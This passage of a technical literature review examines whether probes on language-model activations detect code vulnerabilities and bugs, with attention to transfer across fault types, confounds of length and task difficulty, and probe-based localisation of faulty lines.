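|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.85 | 75.9 | 66.4 | 61.2 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.82 | 79.8 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.84 | 64.5 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 44.7 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.77 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 53.1 |
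| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.79 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 63.4 | 56.2 |

All five win rates on the 147 single-function patches are significantly above 50%. Comparing them with the SVEN results would not isolate the effect of new fault types, because the dataset and the measure also differ. The two middle columns are a better guide, because both come from PatchEval and include patches of every size. On new types, scores fall by about 10 points for the two Qwen models and by at most 3 for the other three. The difference between the columns has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so there is some evidence of a loss for the Qwen models and none for the others. The probes on those three models may have learned little that was specific to a fault type.

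Some of the new types may closely resemble types the probe was trained on. The CWE catalogue is a hierarchy in which operating-system command injection is a special case of general command injection, but the two have different numbers. A vulnerability labelled only with the general type would therefore count as unseen even if the probe was trained on operating-system command injection. Wiryadi does not report win rates for individual types, so the successes could be concentrated among types similar to those in the training set.

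The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all five were tested on the same 147 patches and could use the same visible differences between the old and new code.

### Asking the model directly

Wiryadi also asked each model whether the function contained a vulnerability, using one prompt with no examples, one with a few examples, and one with instructions to reason step by step. The written answers were nearly useless for ranking, because the models gave the same answer for both versions in 72% to 97% of pairs. Comparing the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" almost always gave a ranking, though often a poor one.

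The probe had a higher win rate than every prompt on every model, but its advantage over each model's best prompt was statistically significant only for DeepSeek. DeepSeek also failed more often than the other models to give a verdict.

With the plain prompt, DeepSeek gave the vulnerable version a higher probability of "YES" in only 33.6% of pairs, so it usually rated the repaired function as more likely to be vulnerable. Perhaps the model associates security checks with vulnerabilities, so their presence raises the probability of "YES". Reversing the ranking would give a win rate of about 66%, higher than the probe's 60.8%, although on a slightly smaller set. A probe learns from labelled pairs whether a signal indicates the vulnerable or the repaired version, so part of its advantage over prompting may come from those labels rather than from access to the activations.

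### The flaw or the missing patch

A security fix often adds code, such as an input check or a call that escapes special characters, so the repaired function tends to be longer and to contain recognisable defensive code, whatever the type of flaw. A probe that had learned to recognise these signs of a patch would do well on new types of flaw, even if it detected nothing specific to them.

Wiryadi reports no length baseline. One would be easy to compute by choosing the shorter function in each pair as the vulnerable one and counting how often that is right. If this rule scored about 65%, length alone would be enough to explain the probe's win rate.

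The choice of pooling makes this omission more serious. Cross-validation selected maximum pooling for four models and a sliding-window version of it for the fifth. Maximum pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate $k$ over all $T$ tokens,

$$m_k=\max_{1\le t\le T}h_{t,k}.$$

With more tokens, each maximum is taken over more values. If the activations of the other tokens stayed the same, an added check could raise some coordinates but never lower any. In practice, the activations of later tokens change too, but longer functions should still tend to have higher maxima, and a linear probe can add up small increases over thousands of coordinates.

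Sometimes the flaw is a missing check, so a probe that responds to its absence is correctly detecting the flaw. But the probe might also score a function that checks the wrong variable as if it were repaired. Adding an irrelevant check to the vulnerable function would test this. If the score moved to the level of the repaired version, the probe would be detecting the presence of a check, not whether the check works. Fixes that replace one call with another of similar length, such as `yaml.load` with `yaml.safe_load`, would help show whether the probe responds to the flaw or to the length of the patch.

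### Transfer between families of flaws in C

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, come closest to a full matrix. They studied eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on vulnerable and fixed C code from three datasets. The main dataset has 1,618 pairs. Their mean-difference direction ranked 87% to 88% of held-out pairs correctly across most layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

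They then fitted separate directions for memory safety, injection, resource management and information disclosure, and tested each on the other families. The average accuracy was 83.9%, with 70% to 75% for transfer involving injection. These figures correspond to cosines of roughly 0.86 on average and 0.5 for injection, using the formula above and assuming 87.5% accuracy within a family. The conversion is rough, partly because the matrix averages over all layers and the 87.5% does not.

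The values in the matrix are therefore high almost everywhere, though somewhat lower for injection. Melo and colleagues conclude that the directions are not entirely specific to one family. They also acknowledge that a direction fitted on code before and after a patch may represent code changes in general. Testing that would require similar pairs from ordinary maintenance, such as refactoring, but the C++ refactoring dataset they found has only 16 examples.

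Length may be a confound here too. A fix that adds a check would usually make the code longer, but in the main dataset the vulnerable code is on average 20% longer than the fixed code. Melo and colleagues describe a control that predicts activations from token count, separately for vulnerable and fixed code, and refits the direction on the residuals. But a regression with an intercept leaves residuals that average zero within the group it was fitted on, so fitting the two groups separately would erase the difference between their means. The control must therefore have involved some step that the description omits.

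They report length-control figures for a different task, labelling a function as vulnerable or safe without seeing its partner. On that task, the best AUC was 0.648 before the control and between 0.64 and 0.66 after it. They do not report how many pairs the direction still ranks correctly once length is controlled for.

That number would be useful because the mean difference may mostly reflect input length. In many language models, a few coordinates of the first token's activation have very large, nearly constant values from an early layer until almost the last. If $M$ is one of these values, averaging over $T$ tokens adds $M/T$ to the result, a term that depends only on input length. If this term dominated the mean difference, the direction would be nearly the same in all the middle layers and change abruptly at the end. Melo and colleagues found this pattern. Their directions from layers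 3 to 23 have an average cosine of 0.993 with one another and about zero with the direction from the final layer.

This is a conjecture, and a real vulnerability signal could also be stable across layers. Length would have to change in the same direction in about 87% of pairs to explain the accuracy by itself. Counting those pairs, or leaving the first token out of the average, would show whether the conjecture is right.

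The gap between 87% for pairs and 0.648 for single functions also limits how such a direction could be used. Most differences between functions have nothing to do with security, and comparing a function with its own repaired version removes them. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe on single functions. Melo and colleagues suggest using the direction in code review, where each proposed change supplies a version before and after. But a direction that responds to patches in general would work poorly there, because it could rate a useless check as highly as a real repair.

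### One probe for each weakness

If no general signal exists, researchers can still train a separate probe for each type of fault. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) did this for all nine CWE types in SVEN, using about 50 to 150 training examples per type. Each probe read the last token and was tested on its own type. The input was either the code alone or the code plus two vulnerable and two secure examples. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and guessing gives 50%.

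| Model | Prompting | Probe, code only | Probe, code with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51 | 66 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 49 | 68 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40 | 75 | 82 |

Each probe was tested only on the type of fault it was trained on, so the results are compatible with one general signal or with nine unrelated ones. Yu and colleagues also used the directions to steer models towards safer code, but this didn't require a probe to work on another type either.

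A detector built from separate probes has to run all of them on every program, because nobody knows in advance which flaw a program contains, and the false alarms accumulate. If nine probes each wrongly flagged 20% of secure programs, and their errors were independent, 87% of secure programs would trigger at least one probe. The detector would also miss any type of flaw that had no probe.

The results help with a question Wiryadi leaves open. In preliminary runs, Wiryadi's probes were at chance on the types of weakness that occur mainly in C and C++, which could be due to the language, the sample size or the type of weakness. Five of Yu and colleagues' nine types are mostly in C. If the 79% for the 7B model is an average over nine equally weighted types, those five cannot all have been at chance, because the other four would then need an average accuracy of 115%. Probes can evidently detect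 something in C code when they are trained on the same type of weakness. However, Yu and colleagues split their data at random, and a stricter split by project might lower the scores.

Changing the programming language doesn't necessarily reduce a probe to chance either. When Campos and colleagues moved correctness probes between Python, C++ and Java, the probes lost accuracy but stayed well above chance. The small samples and the change in fault type remain plausible explanations for Wiryadi's result.

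In *LPASS*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict two measures of code complexity, and used the results to decide how many layers to remove from BERT and Gemma. They then fine-tuned the shortened models to detect 12 CWE types in C and C++ code, reaching up to 86.9% accuracy at identifying the type. Wiryadi cites *LPASS* as an earlier use of linear probes to classify vulnerabilities, but the fine-tuned models did the classifying. As Wiryadi says, the weakness types were the same in training and testing.

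The unshortened models separated vulnerable from safe code with F1 scores of 95.3% to 99.5%. The data contained about ten vulnerable samples for every safe one. If F1 was computed for the vulnerable class, a model that always answered "vulnerable" would score 95.2%, so scores at the lower end of that range would be little evidence that a model can tell the two apart.

*LPASS* is more relevant to the problem of patches. One of its complexity measures, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a program, and adding a single `if` check normally raises it by one. To the extent that activations encode this measure, a probe trained on pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs can use it to recognise that kind of fix.

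### Types that share a kind of fix

If probes respond to fixes, fault types with similar fixes should cluster in the matrix. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, collected data that could be used to test this. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each prompt, labelled the answers with the code scanner CodeQL, and paired safe answers with vulnerable ones. Neither program in a pair is a patched version of the other, though the safe one may still contain more checks.

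Separate probes for five CWE types reached 71% to 87% accuracy. The best layer was between 9 and 11 for four types and the last layer for improper certificate validation. Different best layers make a single shared direction less likely but don't rule it out, since a direction can work adequately for two types at a layer that is not the best for either.

Yan and Yao also recorded how the safe program avoids the flaw. It usually adds a check to prevent cross-site scripting, and usually replaces a dangerous call to prevent code injection or unsafe deserialisation (turning untrusted data back into program objects). They did not test a probe trained on one type of flaw on another type. If a code injection probe worked well on deserialisation but poorly on cross-site scripting, the probes would seem to depend on the kind of fix.

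*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) offers weak evidence of such grouping. Its probes use the model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether it will write code that both works and is secure. The average AUC was about 0.70. It was higher for nine vulnerability types in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation and the usual fix inserts a check or a named transformation. The difference had a *p*-value of 0.009, which is too low if the grouping was based on the scores.

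These probes run before any code exists, so they cannot detect a flaw in it. High scores for two types also do not mean that the probe for one type works on the other. Still, Wiryadi's four training types all fit this group's description. Splitting the 234 PatchEval vulnerabilities by whether they fit it would show whether the transfer extends beyond the group.

### Ordinary logic bugs

No published study appears to contain such a matrix for ordinary logic bugs. The mutants that Ribeiro and colleagues made would be good material for one, because each comes from a known rule. Their 20 mutation operators would give 400 combinations of training and test type, although the rarer operators might produce too few mutants to estimate a direction reliably.

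The matrix would also control for program length, because deleting a statement makes the faulty program shorter, while changing `a` to `a + 1` makes it longer. A probe that had learned from deletions that shorter programs are faulty would score below 50% on the second kind of pair, while one that detected faults would score above 50%. Replacing `==` with `!=` leaves the length almost unchanged and would provide a third comparison.

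Mutants that pass the tests would again be a useful control, because a probe that responds to odd-looking edits could score well in all 400 entries.

The closest evidence on how security flaws relate to ordinary bugs comes from Yan and Yao. They fitted a safety direction on safe and vulnerable programs, and a correctness direction on working and broken programs, as judged by GPT-4.1, that were all safe according to CodeQL. They then measured the cosine between the two directions at each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The average cosine was between −0.16 and +0.08 for every CWE type.

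An average near zero could result from positive cosines at some heads cancelling negative ones at others. But if most of the individual cosines are also small, a direction fitted on security flaws would do little to help find a wrong loop bound, and those heads would be unlikely to have a single direction for every kind of fault.

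## Using a probe to find the faulty line

The probes described so far give each program a single score, without showing which part of the program produced it. A few researchers have used probes to find the faulty line. *Where's the Bug?* (Stein, Wayne and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Bug Attention Probe, which learns from programs labelled only as buggy or clean. Across eight datasets, it ranked a faulty line first in 35% of programs on average, compared with 9% for random choice. But about two thirds of its lead over a simple linear probe comes from syntax errors, and its lead over random choice was much smaller on a set of newer bugs.

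### What the location can reveal

A model that reads from left to right has no information about a fault until it reaches the faulty token. The score of a probe that tracks the fault should therefore change at that token or soon after, while a probe that tracks naming style or the programmer's skill should pick up a little evidence from many parts of the program.

Lines in the same program share a task and usually an author, so ranking them against each other removes two of the confounds in whole-program scores. However, lines still differ in length, position and statement type, so a probe that always chose the longest condition might beat random choice without detecting any bug.

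The timing of the probe's response is weaker evidence than it seems when the test uses single-fault pairs. A correct program and its mutant have identical tokens before the edit, so a left-to-right model computes identical activations for those tokens. Any probe, even one for line length, will therefore give the two programs the same score before the edit and can only separate them from the edit onward. A fairer test compares a harmful edit with a harmless one in the same place.

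The evidence of a fault can also be strongest on a correct line. Activations carry information from earlier tokens, so a probe may best detect an error in line 3 at the end of line 4, after the model has processed how the program uses the result. If the fault is a missing check, the program contains no faulty token for the probe to locate.

### How the Bug Attention Probe works

Attention is the mechanism by which a language model mixes information from several tokens into the activation of one. Stein and colleagues put a single new attention layer on top of a frozen Llama-3.2 model and trained it to separate buggy from clean programs. The frozen model supplies one activation $z_j$ for each of the program's $T$ tokens. In each attention head $m$, the new layer compares the last token with every token $j$ and assigns weights that sum to one:

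$$a_{m,j}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_m\cdot k_{m,j}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Here $q_m$ is a vector computed from the last token, $k_{m,j}$ is a vector computed from token $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each vector. The layer uses these weights to combine information from the tokens, and a small neural network turns the result into a probability that the program is buggy. Training adjusts the new layer and the small network to match the buggy/clean labels.

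To find the bug, the method ignores the verdict and uses the weights. It averages them over the $M$ heads and adds up the averages within each line $i$:

$$\bar a_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}a_{m,j},\qquad \ell_i=\sum_{j\in\text{line }i}\bar a_j.$$

The line with the highest $\ell_i$ is considered the most likely to contain the bug. Stein and colleagues reason that a probe trained to detect bugs will learn to attend to the tokens most informative about them, and that these tokens will often be where the bug is.

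The example below uses a version of the failing HumanEval/121 solution. The code should sum the odd values at even positions, but its loop starts at 1 instead of 0. The weights are invented, and the 22 tokens are simplified.

| Line | Invented weights $\bar a_j$ | Sum | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `def sum_odds_at_even_positions(lst):` | 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.030 |
| 2. `total = 0` | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
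| 3. `for i in range(1, len(lst), 2):` | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.16, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.058 |
| 4. `if lst[i] % 2 != 0:` | 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.044 |
| 5. `total += lst[i]` | 0.03, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.037 |
| 6. `return total` | 0.08, 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.090 |

The method correctly ranks line 3 first, and the token with the highest weight is the faulty 1. But line 3 is also the longest line, so it would still rank first, with a sum of 0.27, if every token had the same weight, $1/22$. Averaging the weights instead of adding them would remove this advantage, but then line 6 would rank first.

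Stein and colleagues compare their probe with choosing a line at random, but not with always choosing the longest line. Long lines may contain more bugs, so choosing the longest could be a harder baseline to beat.

The probe receives only the code, and without the function's name or a comment stating its purpose, nothing in that code would make 1 the wrong starting position. A bug's location can also be ambiguous. Stein and colleagues define it as a line whose modification would remove the bug. Taken literally, this definition includes line 6, because someone could replace it with a one-line expression that computes the right answer from scratch.

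### Results on eight datasets

Three of the eight datasets contain syntax errors: Python and Java code from GitHub, and C programs by students (DeepFix). Another three contain ordinary bugs: Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs, and two large sets of small mistakes in Python (TSSB-3M) and Java (ManySStuBs4J). The last two, Juliet-Java and Juliet-C, contain artificial programs with security weaknesses. Stein and colleagues renamed the variables and functions whose names revealed the weaknesses.

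The table gives the percentage of programs in which each method ranked a faulty line first, averaged over the datasets in each group. The group averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Syntax errors (3 datasets) | Ordinary bugs (3) | Security weaknesses (2) | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.1 | 11.2 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Prompting GPT-4o | 27.9 | 19.3 | 1.8 | 18.1 |
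| Linear probe | 27.1 | 23.9 | 4.6 | 20.2 |
| WELL with CodeBERT | 41.2 | 9.8 | 13.8 | 22.6 |
| GridLoc | 34.5 | 29.7 | 9.9 | 26.6 |
| Bug Attention Probe | 54.1 | 28.7 | 15.7 | 35.0 |

GridLoc is an earlier attention probe that computes its weights with a recurrent network, which processes tokens one after another. WELL trains an entire model to detect bugs and ranks lines by the attention in that model's last layer. The linear probe, GridLoc and the Bug Attention Probe all use the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2.

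The Bug Attention Probe has the best overall average, but other methods match or beat it on some datasets. GridLoc scored higher on TSSB-3M (26.2% against 23.7%) and ManySStuBs4J (33.9% against 29.1%), although both gaps are within the combined error bars. On Juliet-Java, the Bug Attention Probe scored 9.6%, below GridLoc's 15.8% and WELL's 21.6%. WELL and the Bug Attention Probe both scored 57.5% on Python syntax errors.

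These differences matter when applying the headline average to logic errors. A missing bracket breaks a rule of the language, so finding it doesn't require knowing what the program should do. The Bug Attention Probe leads the linear probe by 27 points on syntax errors and by about 5 on ordinary bugs.

The scoring method may also put the linear probe at a disadvantage. Stein and colleagues trained it on the last token of each program, applied it to every token, and summed the token scores in each line as before. Suppose such a probe detects the fault perfectly, scoring 0 at every token before the fault and 1 from the faulty token onwards. In the example, the sums would be 3 for line 3, 5 for line 4, 3 for line 5 and 2 for line 6, so the method would choose line 4. Ranking lines by how much the score rises within them would correctly choose line 3. The activations may therefore contain more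 information about the fault's location than the linear probe's 20.2% suggests.

One baseline, LLMAO, learned from labels that mark the faulty lines, but it averaged only 12.6% with the same Llama model. Stein and colleagues think such methods are weak because good line labels are scarce. Exact labels should help if there are enough of them, but a method can evidently do better by learning from many programs with labels that are easier to get.

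### Newer bugs and longer functions

Stein and colleagues also trained the probes on the older Defects4J bugs and tested them on 437 bugs from a version released in November 2024. The figures are again the percentage of bugs for which the probe ranked a faulty line first.

| Method | Older Defects4J bugs | Newer Defects4J bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| Linear probe | 27.9 | 15.6 |
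| GridLoc | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Prompting Llama-3.3-70B | 26.9 | 21.5 |
| Bug Attention Probe | 33.4 | 24.6 |

The linear probe and GridLoc dropped to the level of random choice. The Bug Attention Probe still beat random choice by 8 points, down from 19. With 437 bugs, its score has a standard error of about 2 points, so that lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 3-point lead over the prompted Llama model could be. When a faulty line anywhere in a method's first five choices counts as a success, the Bug Attention Probe scored 58.3%, GPT-4o 57.9% and random choice 51.2%.

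Random choice performs this well because many functions contain several faulty lines, and finding any one of them counts as a success. On the older bugs with at least two faulty lines, Stein and colleagues also measured what share of the top choices were faulty. For the first two choices, the share was 28.9% for the Bug Attention Probe, 25.0% for the best prompted model and 20.1% for random choice.

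Length is a more severe limit. The Bug Attention Probe beat the prompted models on code of 10 to 50 lines, but at 60 lines and above every method was close to random. Longer code has more lines that could be picked by mistake, and the evidence can be further from the last token. Training the probe on longer functions would help show whether the limit comes from the activations or the training data.

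### Attention as evidence

A high attention weight means that the probe took a large share of its mixture from a token. It doesn't mean that the token caused the verdict. If $v_{m,j}$ is the information that head $m$ takes from token $j$, the head's output is

$$o_m=\sum_j a_{m,j}\,v_{m,j}.$$

Suppose the verdict depends on this output along some direction $u$. Token $j$ then contributes $a_{m,j}(u\cdot v_{m,j})$, which can be small even when $a_{m,j}$ is large. In the worked example, let each unit of attention on line 3 push the verdict towards "buggy" by 0.1, and each unit on line 6 by 1.5. Line 3 would contribute $0.35\times0.1=0.035$ and line 6 $0.18\times1.5=0.27$. The method would still choose line 3, although line 6 would have nearly eight times the effect.

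A standard transformer layer also has a shortcut that passes the last token's activation around the attention step. If the probe keeps this shortcut, it could classify programs using only the information already in that activation from the frozen model. The attention weights would then have little influence on the decision.

Even a faithful measure of each token's contribution would not always identify the faulty line, because a token's activation can include information from other tokens. For example, line 6 could contribute the most because its last token's activation carries evidence about line 3. Attention is therefore more useful for choosing which lines to inspect than for explaining the probe's prediction.

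A more direct test of whether the probe's prediction depends on the fault would compare how the prediction changes after a repair with how it changes after a harmless edit. This could be done, for example, on the mutants that Ribeiro and colleagues made.

### Detection without localisation

Stein and colleagues also tried WELL with Llama-3.2-11B in place of CodeBERT. This version almost always ranked the first line highest, probably because many left-to-right models put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. It averaged 6.7%, below random choice. CodeBERT processes the text in both directions and did not have this problem.

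The failure to locate the faulty line is only weak evidence that the detector relies on general quality. Stein and colleagues report how well each method ranked lines but not how well it separated buggy from clean programs, so the result doesn't show that the detector failed to detect bugs. Even if it had separated the programs perfectly, its failure to locate the fault could have several explanations. It might use general quality, which has no single location. It might use a fault signal that the model had already moved to another token. Or the attention in the detector's last layer might be the wrong place to look for what it used.

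Good localisation scores also need careful interpretation. On the older Defects4J bugs, the same detector scored 23.6%, well above random choice and close to GPT-4o's 24.9%. If it nearly always chose the first line there too, a fixed rule that ignores the code would do almost as well on this dataset as prompting GPT-4o. A baseline that always chooses the same position would therefore be as useful for comparison as one that always chooses the longest line.

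There is stronger evidence that some detectors rely on something other than a faulty line. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, the master's thesis mentioned earlier, Klassert trained separate probes on the first and last tokens of model-written code. These are the AUCs for predicting whether the program passes its tests:

| Model that wrote the programs | LiveCodeBench, first code token | LiveCodeBench, last code token | BigCodeBench, first code token | BigCodeBench, last code token |
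|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

At the first code token, the model has not yet written the faulty line. A probe that predicts failure at this point may be detecting a mistaken plan in an explanation written before the code, but it could also be detecting task difficulty. On LiveCodeBench, probing at the last token instead raises the AUC by at most 0.06, so a high score at the last token is little evidence that the probe has found a fault in the code. On BigCodeBench, the gain is up to 0.09, so the probe may be using more information from the program itself.

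The signal is also spread across many positions. When Klassert trained and tested a probe at random positions from the start of the code to the end of the response, the AUC for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench was still 0.82. Many of these positions must come before the fault.

### Line scores from a model's own activations

Training a probe on line labels removes the need to interpret attention. To get these labels, Klassert had another model repair failing LiveCodeBench programs with as few edits as possible. If a repair passed the tests, Klassert labelled each line it changed as faulty. If the repair only inserted code, Klassert labelled a neighbouring line instead. In a manual check of 100 programs, the labels matched the bug's apparent location in nearly 90% of cases.

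The probes again used decision trees on the model's last layer. One version scored every token and gave each line its highest token score. The other used only the last token of each line. The table shows how often, in per cent, a faulty line ranked first or in the top three for programs already known to fail.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, first | Qwen3-Coder, first three | gpt-oss-20b, first | gpt-oss-20b, first three |
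|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37.7 | 58.8 | 19.4 | 38.4 |
| Last token of each line | 56.7 | 73.6 | 34.2 | 62.0 |
| Highest token score | 61.6 | 80.5 | 49.4 | 70.9 |

The 80.5% is less impressive given that random choice scores 58.8%. Some repairs rewrote much of the program, so about 42% of the lines in Qwen3-Coder's failing programs counted as faulty, compared with 17% for gpt-oss-20b. Both probes still beat random choice by a wide margin, which is good evidence that the activations contain information about individual lines.

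Part of that information could again be line length. A long line has more tokens, so it is more likely both to contain one with a high score and to be changed by a repair. The thesis doesn't compare the probes with a baseline that always chooses the longest line.

Finding faulty lines in a mixture of working and failing programs was harder. The AUC was 0.72 to 0.76, but the F1 score never exceeded about 0.32, even with a threshold chosen afterwards. Correct lines greatly outnumber faulty ones here, so even a fairly good ranking produces many false alarms. The thesis therefore recommends using one probe to flag suspicious programs and a second to rank the lines within them.

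*Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces PtTrust, a method that uses the activation at the end of each line, where the model has read the whole line. PtTrust first compresses these activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each activation with a few active features. It then learns to rank lines from a small set of Python programs with labeled lines. GPT-4o supplied many of the labels.

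PtTrust was tested on three kinds of task that differed from its labelled data: editing code (EditEval), translating it between languages (Code Lingua) and repairing Java bugs (Defects4J). The table gives the percentage of all faulty tokens that fell in the top-ranked line, averaged over Code Llama, StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Method | EditEval | Code Lingua | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on earlier context | 11.9 | 4.6 | 12.0 |
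| Probe on raw activations | 22.3 | 8.2 | 15.2 |
| Token uncertainty | 25.1 | 3.5 | 23.6 |
| PtTrust | 31.3 | 20.5 | 22.9 |

PtTrust's advantage is clearest on translation. On Defects4J, it was no better on average than token uncertainty, which uses only the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. The probe on raw activations did worse than token uncertainty on two of the three tasks, which suggests it did not transfer well from its small training set. Line length could also affect these figures, because the training procedure ranked longer faulty lines above shorter ones and the measure counts faulty tokens.

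PtTrust also shows that localisation can work better than detection. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of features to classify entire programs. On Code Llama's translations, the classifier was 50.8% accurate. Always answering "wrong" would have been more accurate, since 54% of the programs were wrong. Yet PtTrust ranked the lines of those translations far better than the other methods did. A line probe may detect that one line is odder than its neighbours without being able to tell whether that line is a bug.

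In *CoHalLo*, Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025) locate faulty lines another way. They train small code models such as CodeBERT to detect faulty AI-written code, then use a probe to reconstruct the program's syntax tree from the model's activations. They assume that training strengthens the parts of the tree that matter for detection and suppresses the rest, so they rank lines by comparing the reconstructed tree with the real one. The method ranked a faulty line first in 42.5% of cases and among the first ten in 83.3%. As with attention, these results need caution, because the detector may not have used the syntax that is easy to recover from its activations.

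### Asking a model for the faulty line

The comparison between the Bug Attention Probe and GPT-4o may understate how well prompting works. Stein and colleagues asked for the five most suspicious lines in a fixed format and "NOTHING ELSE", so GPT-4o could not write out its reasoning first. But the one model that did reason, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to reason at length, averaged 13.1%, compared with 16.2% for the ordinary version, and often treated harmless lines as suspicious.

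The probe's advantage in memory use is clearer. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 28.2% on the older Defects4J bugs, slightly above the 26.9% for prompting Llama-3.3-70B, and needed about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of more than 150. The probe's lead over prompting the *same* model shrank as the models grew. The prompted models in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of whether a probe would beat today's strongest models.

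Prompted models can do much better on short programs with one faulty line. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash located 77% of such bugs in HumanEval-Java in at least one of ten attempts. This figure overstates the benefit to a developer who doesn't know which attempt to trust. Most models did much worse when two or three lines were faulty. For Defects4J bugs with four or more faulty lines, success was close to zero even when the prompt included a bug report. Without the report, all the models did much worse on Defects4J, although they could still find some of the suspicious lines.

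The prompted model gets a bug report that describes what the program should have done, which may not be clear from the code alone. The Bug Attention Probe does not get this information. Giving both the same task description would improve the comparison and allow the probe to detect code that is reasonable in itself but wrong for the task.

Finding the faulty line is harder still in a whole file. Rozanov (2026), in *Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification*, notes that methods that have a model reason through a file step by step can take minutes and thousands of tokens. He instead adds small prediction heads to a language model so it can classify lines directly, using the full file as context, and reports the best results among similar methods. Unlike with a probe on a frozen model, some of the accuracy may come from the new training, so the results can't show what the original activations contained.

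## Length, task difficulty and familiarity as rival explanations

A probe can do well at finding faulty lines by picking long ones. Similarly, a probe that scores whole programs may be detecting that the task is hard, the program is long, or the code is unlike anything in the model's training data, all of which tend to go with failure. The evidence is strongest for difficulty. Campos and colleagues fitted a probe to Qwen3-Coder's activations at the end of the problem statement, before any code, and it predicted which of the model's programs would pass with an AUC of 0.891. On pairs of programs for the same problem, it scored 0.514, which is about chance.

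### Predicting failure before any code exists

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Carlo Di Cicco studied this kind of early signal in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model made one attempt at each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and solved 178. Di Cicco took the activation at the last prompt token, reduced it to the principal components that hold 95% of the variance, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the attempt passed. The average AUC on held-out tasks was 0.881 over 50 random splits. Using only the number of tokens in the prompt gave an AUC of 0.657.

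Before the model has written any code, there is no bug to detect, so the probe may be detecting that the task is hard for this model, that the model saw a similar task in training, or that the model is about to take a wrong approach. Comparing tasks published before and after the model's training cutoff would help separate difficulty from familiarity.

Another possible explanation is the length limit. Di Cicco stopped every answer after 1,024 new tokens, so a task that needs a long answer could fail because the limit cut the program short. A probe that predicted answer length would then appear to predict errors.

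The model's activations at the last token of a finished program can contain any information they contained at the last token of the prompt, so a probe on finished code could rely only on that information and not on the program itself.

### Removing the effect of prompt length

Di Cicco removed prompt length from the activations before fitting the probe. For each of the 2,560 coordinates $k$, he fitted a straight line that predicts the coordinate from the number of prompt tokens $n$, and subtracted the prediction:

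$$\tilde h_k=h_k-(\hat a_k+\hat b_k n).$$

He estimated $\hat a_k$ and $\hat b_k$ on the training tasks only and applied them to the test tasks. With the new activations, the AUC fell from 0.881 to 0.842.

A linear correction for prompt length removes only its linear effect, so a nonlinear effect could remain. But Di Cicco also tried to predict success from length with three nonlinear models, and none exceeded an AUC of 0.657. Any remaining effect of length therefore can't explain an AUC of 0.842 by itself.

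They don't have to, because the procedure doesn't remove difficulty. The invented example below has four tasks and one coordinate that rises with both length and difficulty. The fitted line is $0.01n$.

| Task | Prompt tokens | Difficulty | Result | Coordinate | Prediction from length | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | Easy | Passes | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 200 | Hard | Fails | 3 | 2 | +1 |
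| C | 400 | Easy | Passes | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| D | 400 | Hard | Fails | 5 | 4 | +1 |

Before length is removed, tasks B and C have the same value, and a probe that treats low values as a sign of success has an AUC of 0.875. Removing length raises the AUC to 1 by making the probe better at detecting difficulty.

Hard tasks often have longer descriptions, and when they do, the procedure also removes some of the difficulty signal. Suppose the coordinate is $h=bn+cd$, where $n$ is length and $d$ is difficulty. Suppose also that $d=\delta_0+\delta_1n+e$, where $e$ is the part of difficulty that length doesn't predict. The fitted slope is then $b+c\delta_1$ and the residual is $ce$. The drop from 0.881 to 0.842 may therefore include some loss of difficulty signal, and the remaining 0.842 may still mostly reflect difficulty.

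LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, so a baseline that uses only this label would be simple to compute. Di Cicco reports neither this baseline nor the probe's AUC within each difficulty level. Tasks within a level would still differ in how hard they are for a particular model. The only way to hold difficulty fully constant is to compare several attempts at the same task.

### Comparing programs for the same problem

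Campos and colleagues made this comparison with up to ten programs per problem. The table shows averages over Python, C++ and Java, with each probe fitted and tested on a single language. The pooled column compares programs across all problems, while the last column uses only pairs in which both programs answer the same problem.

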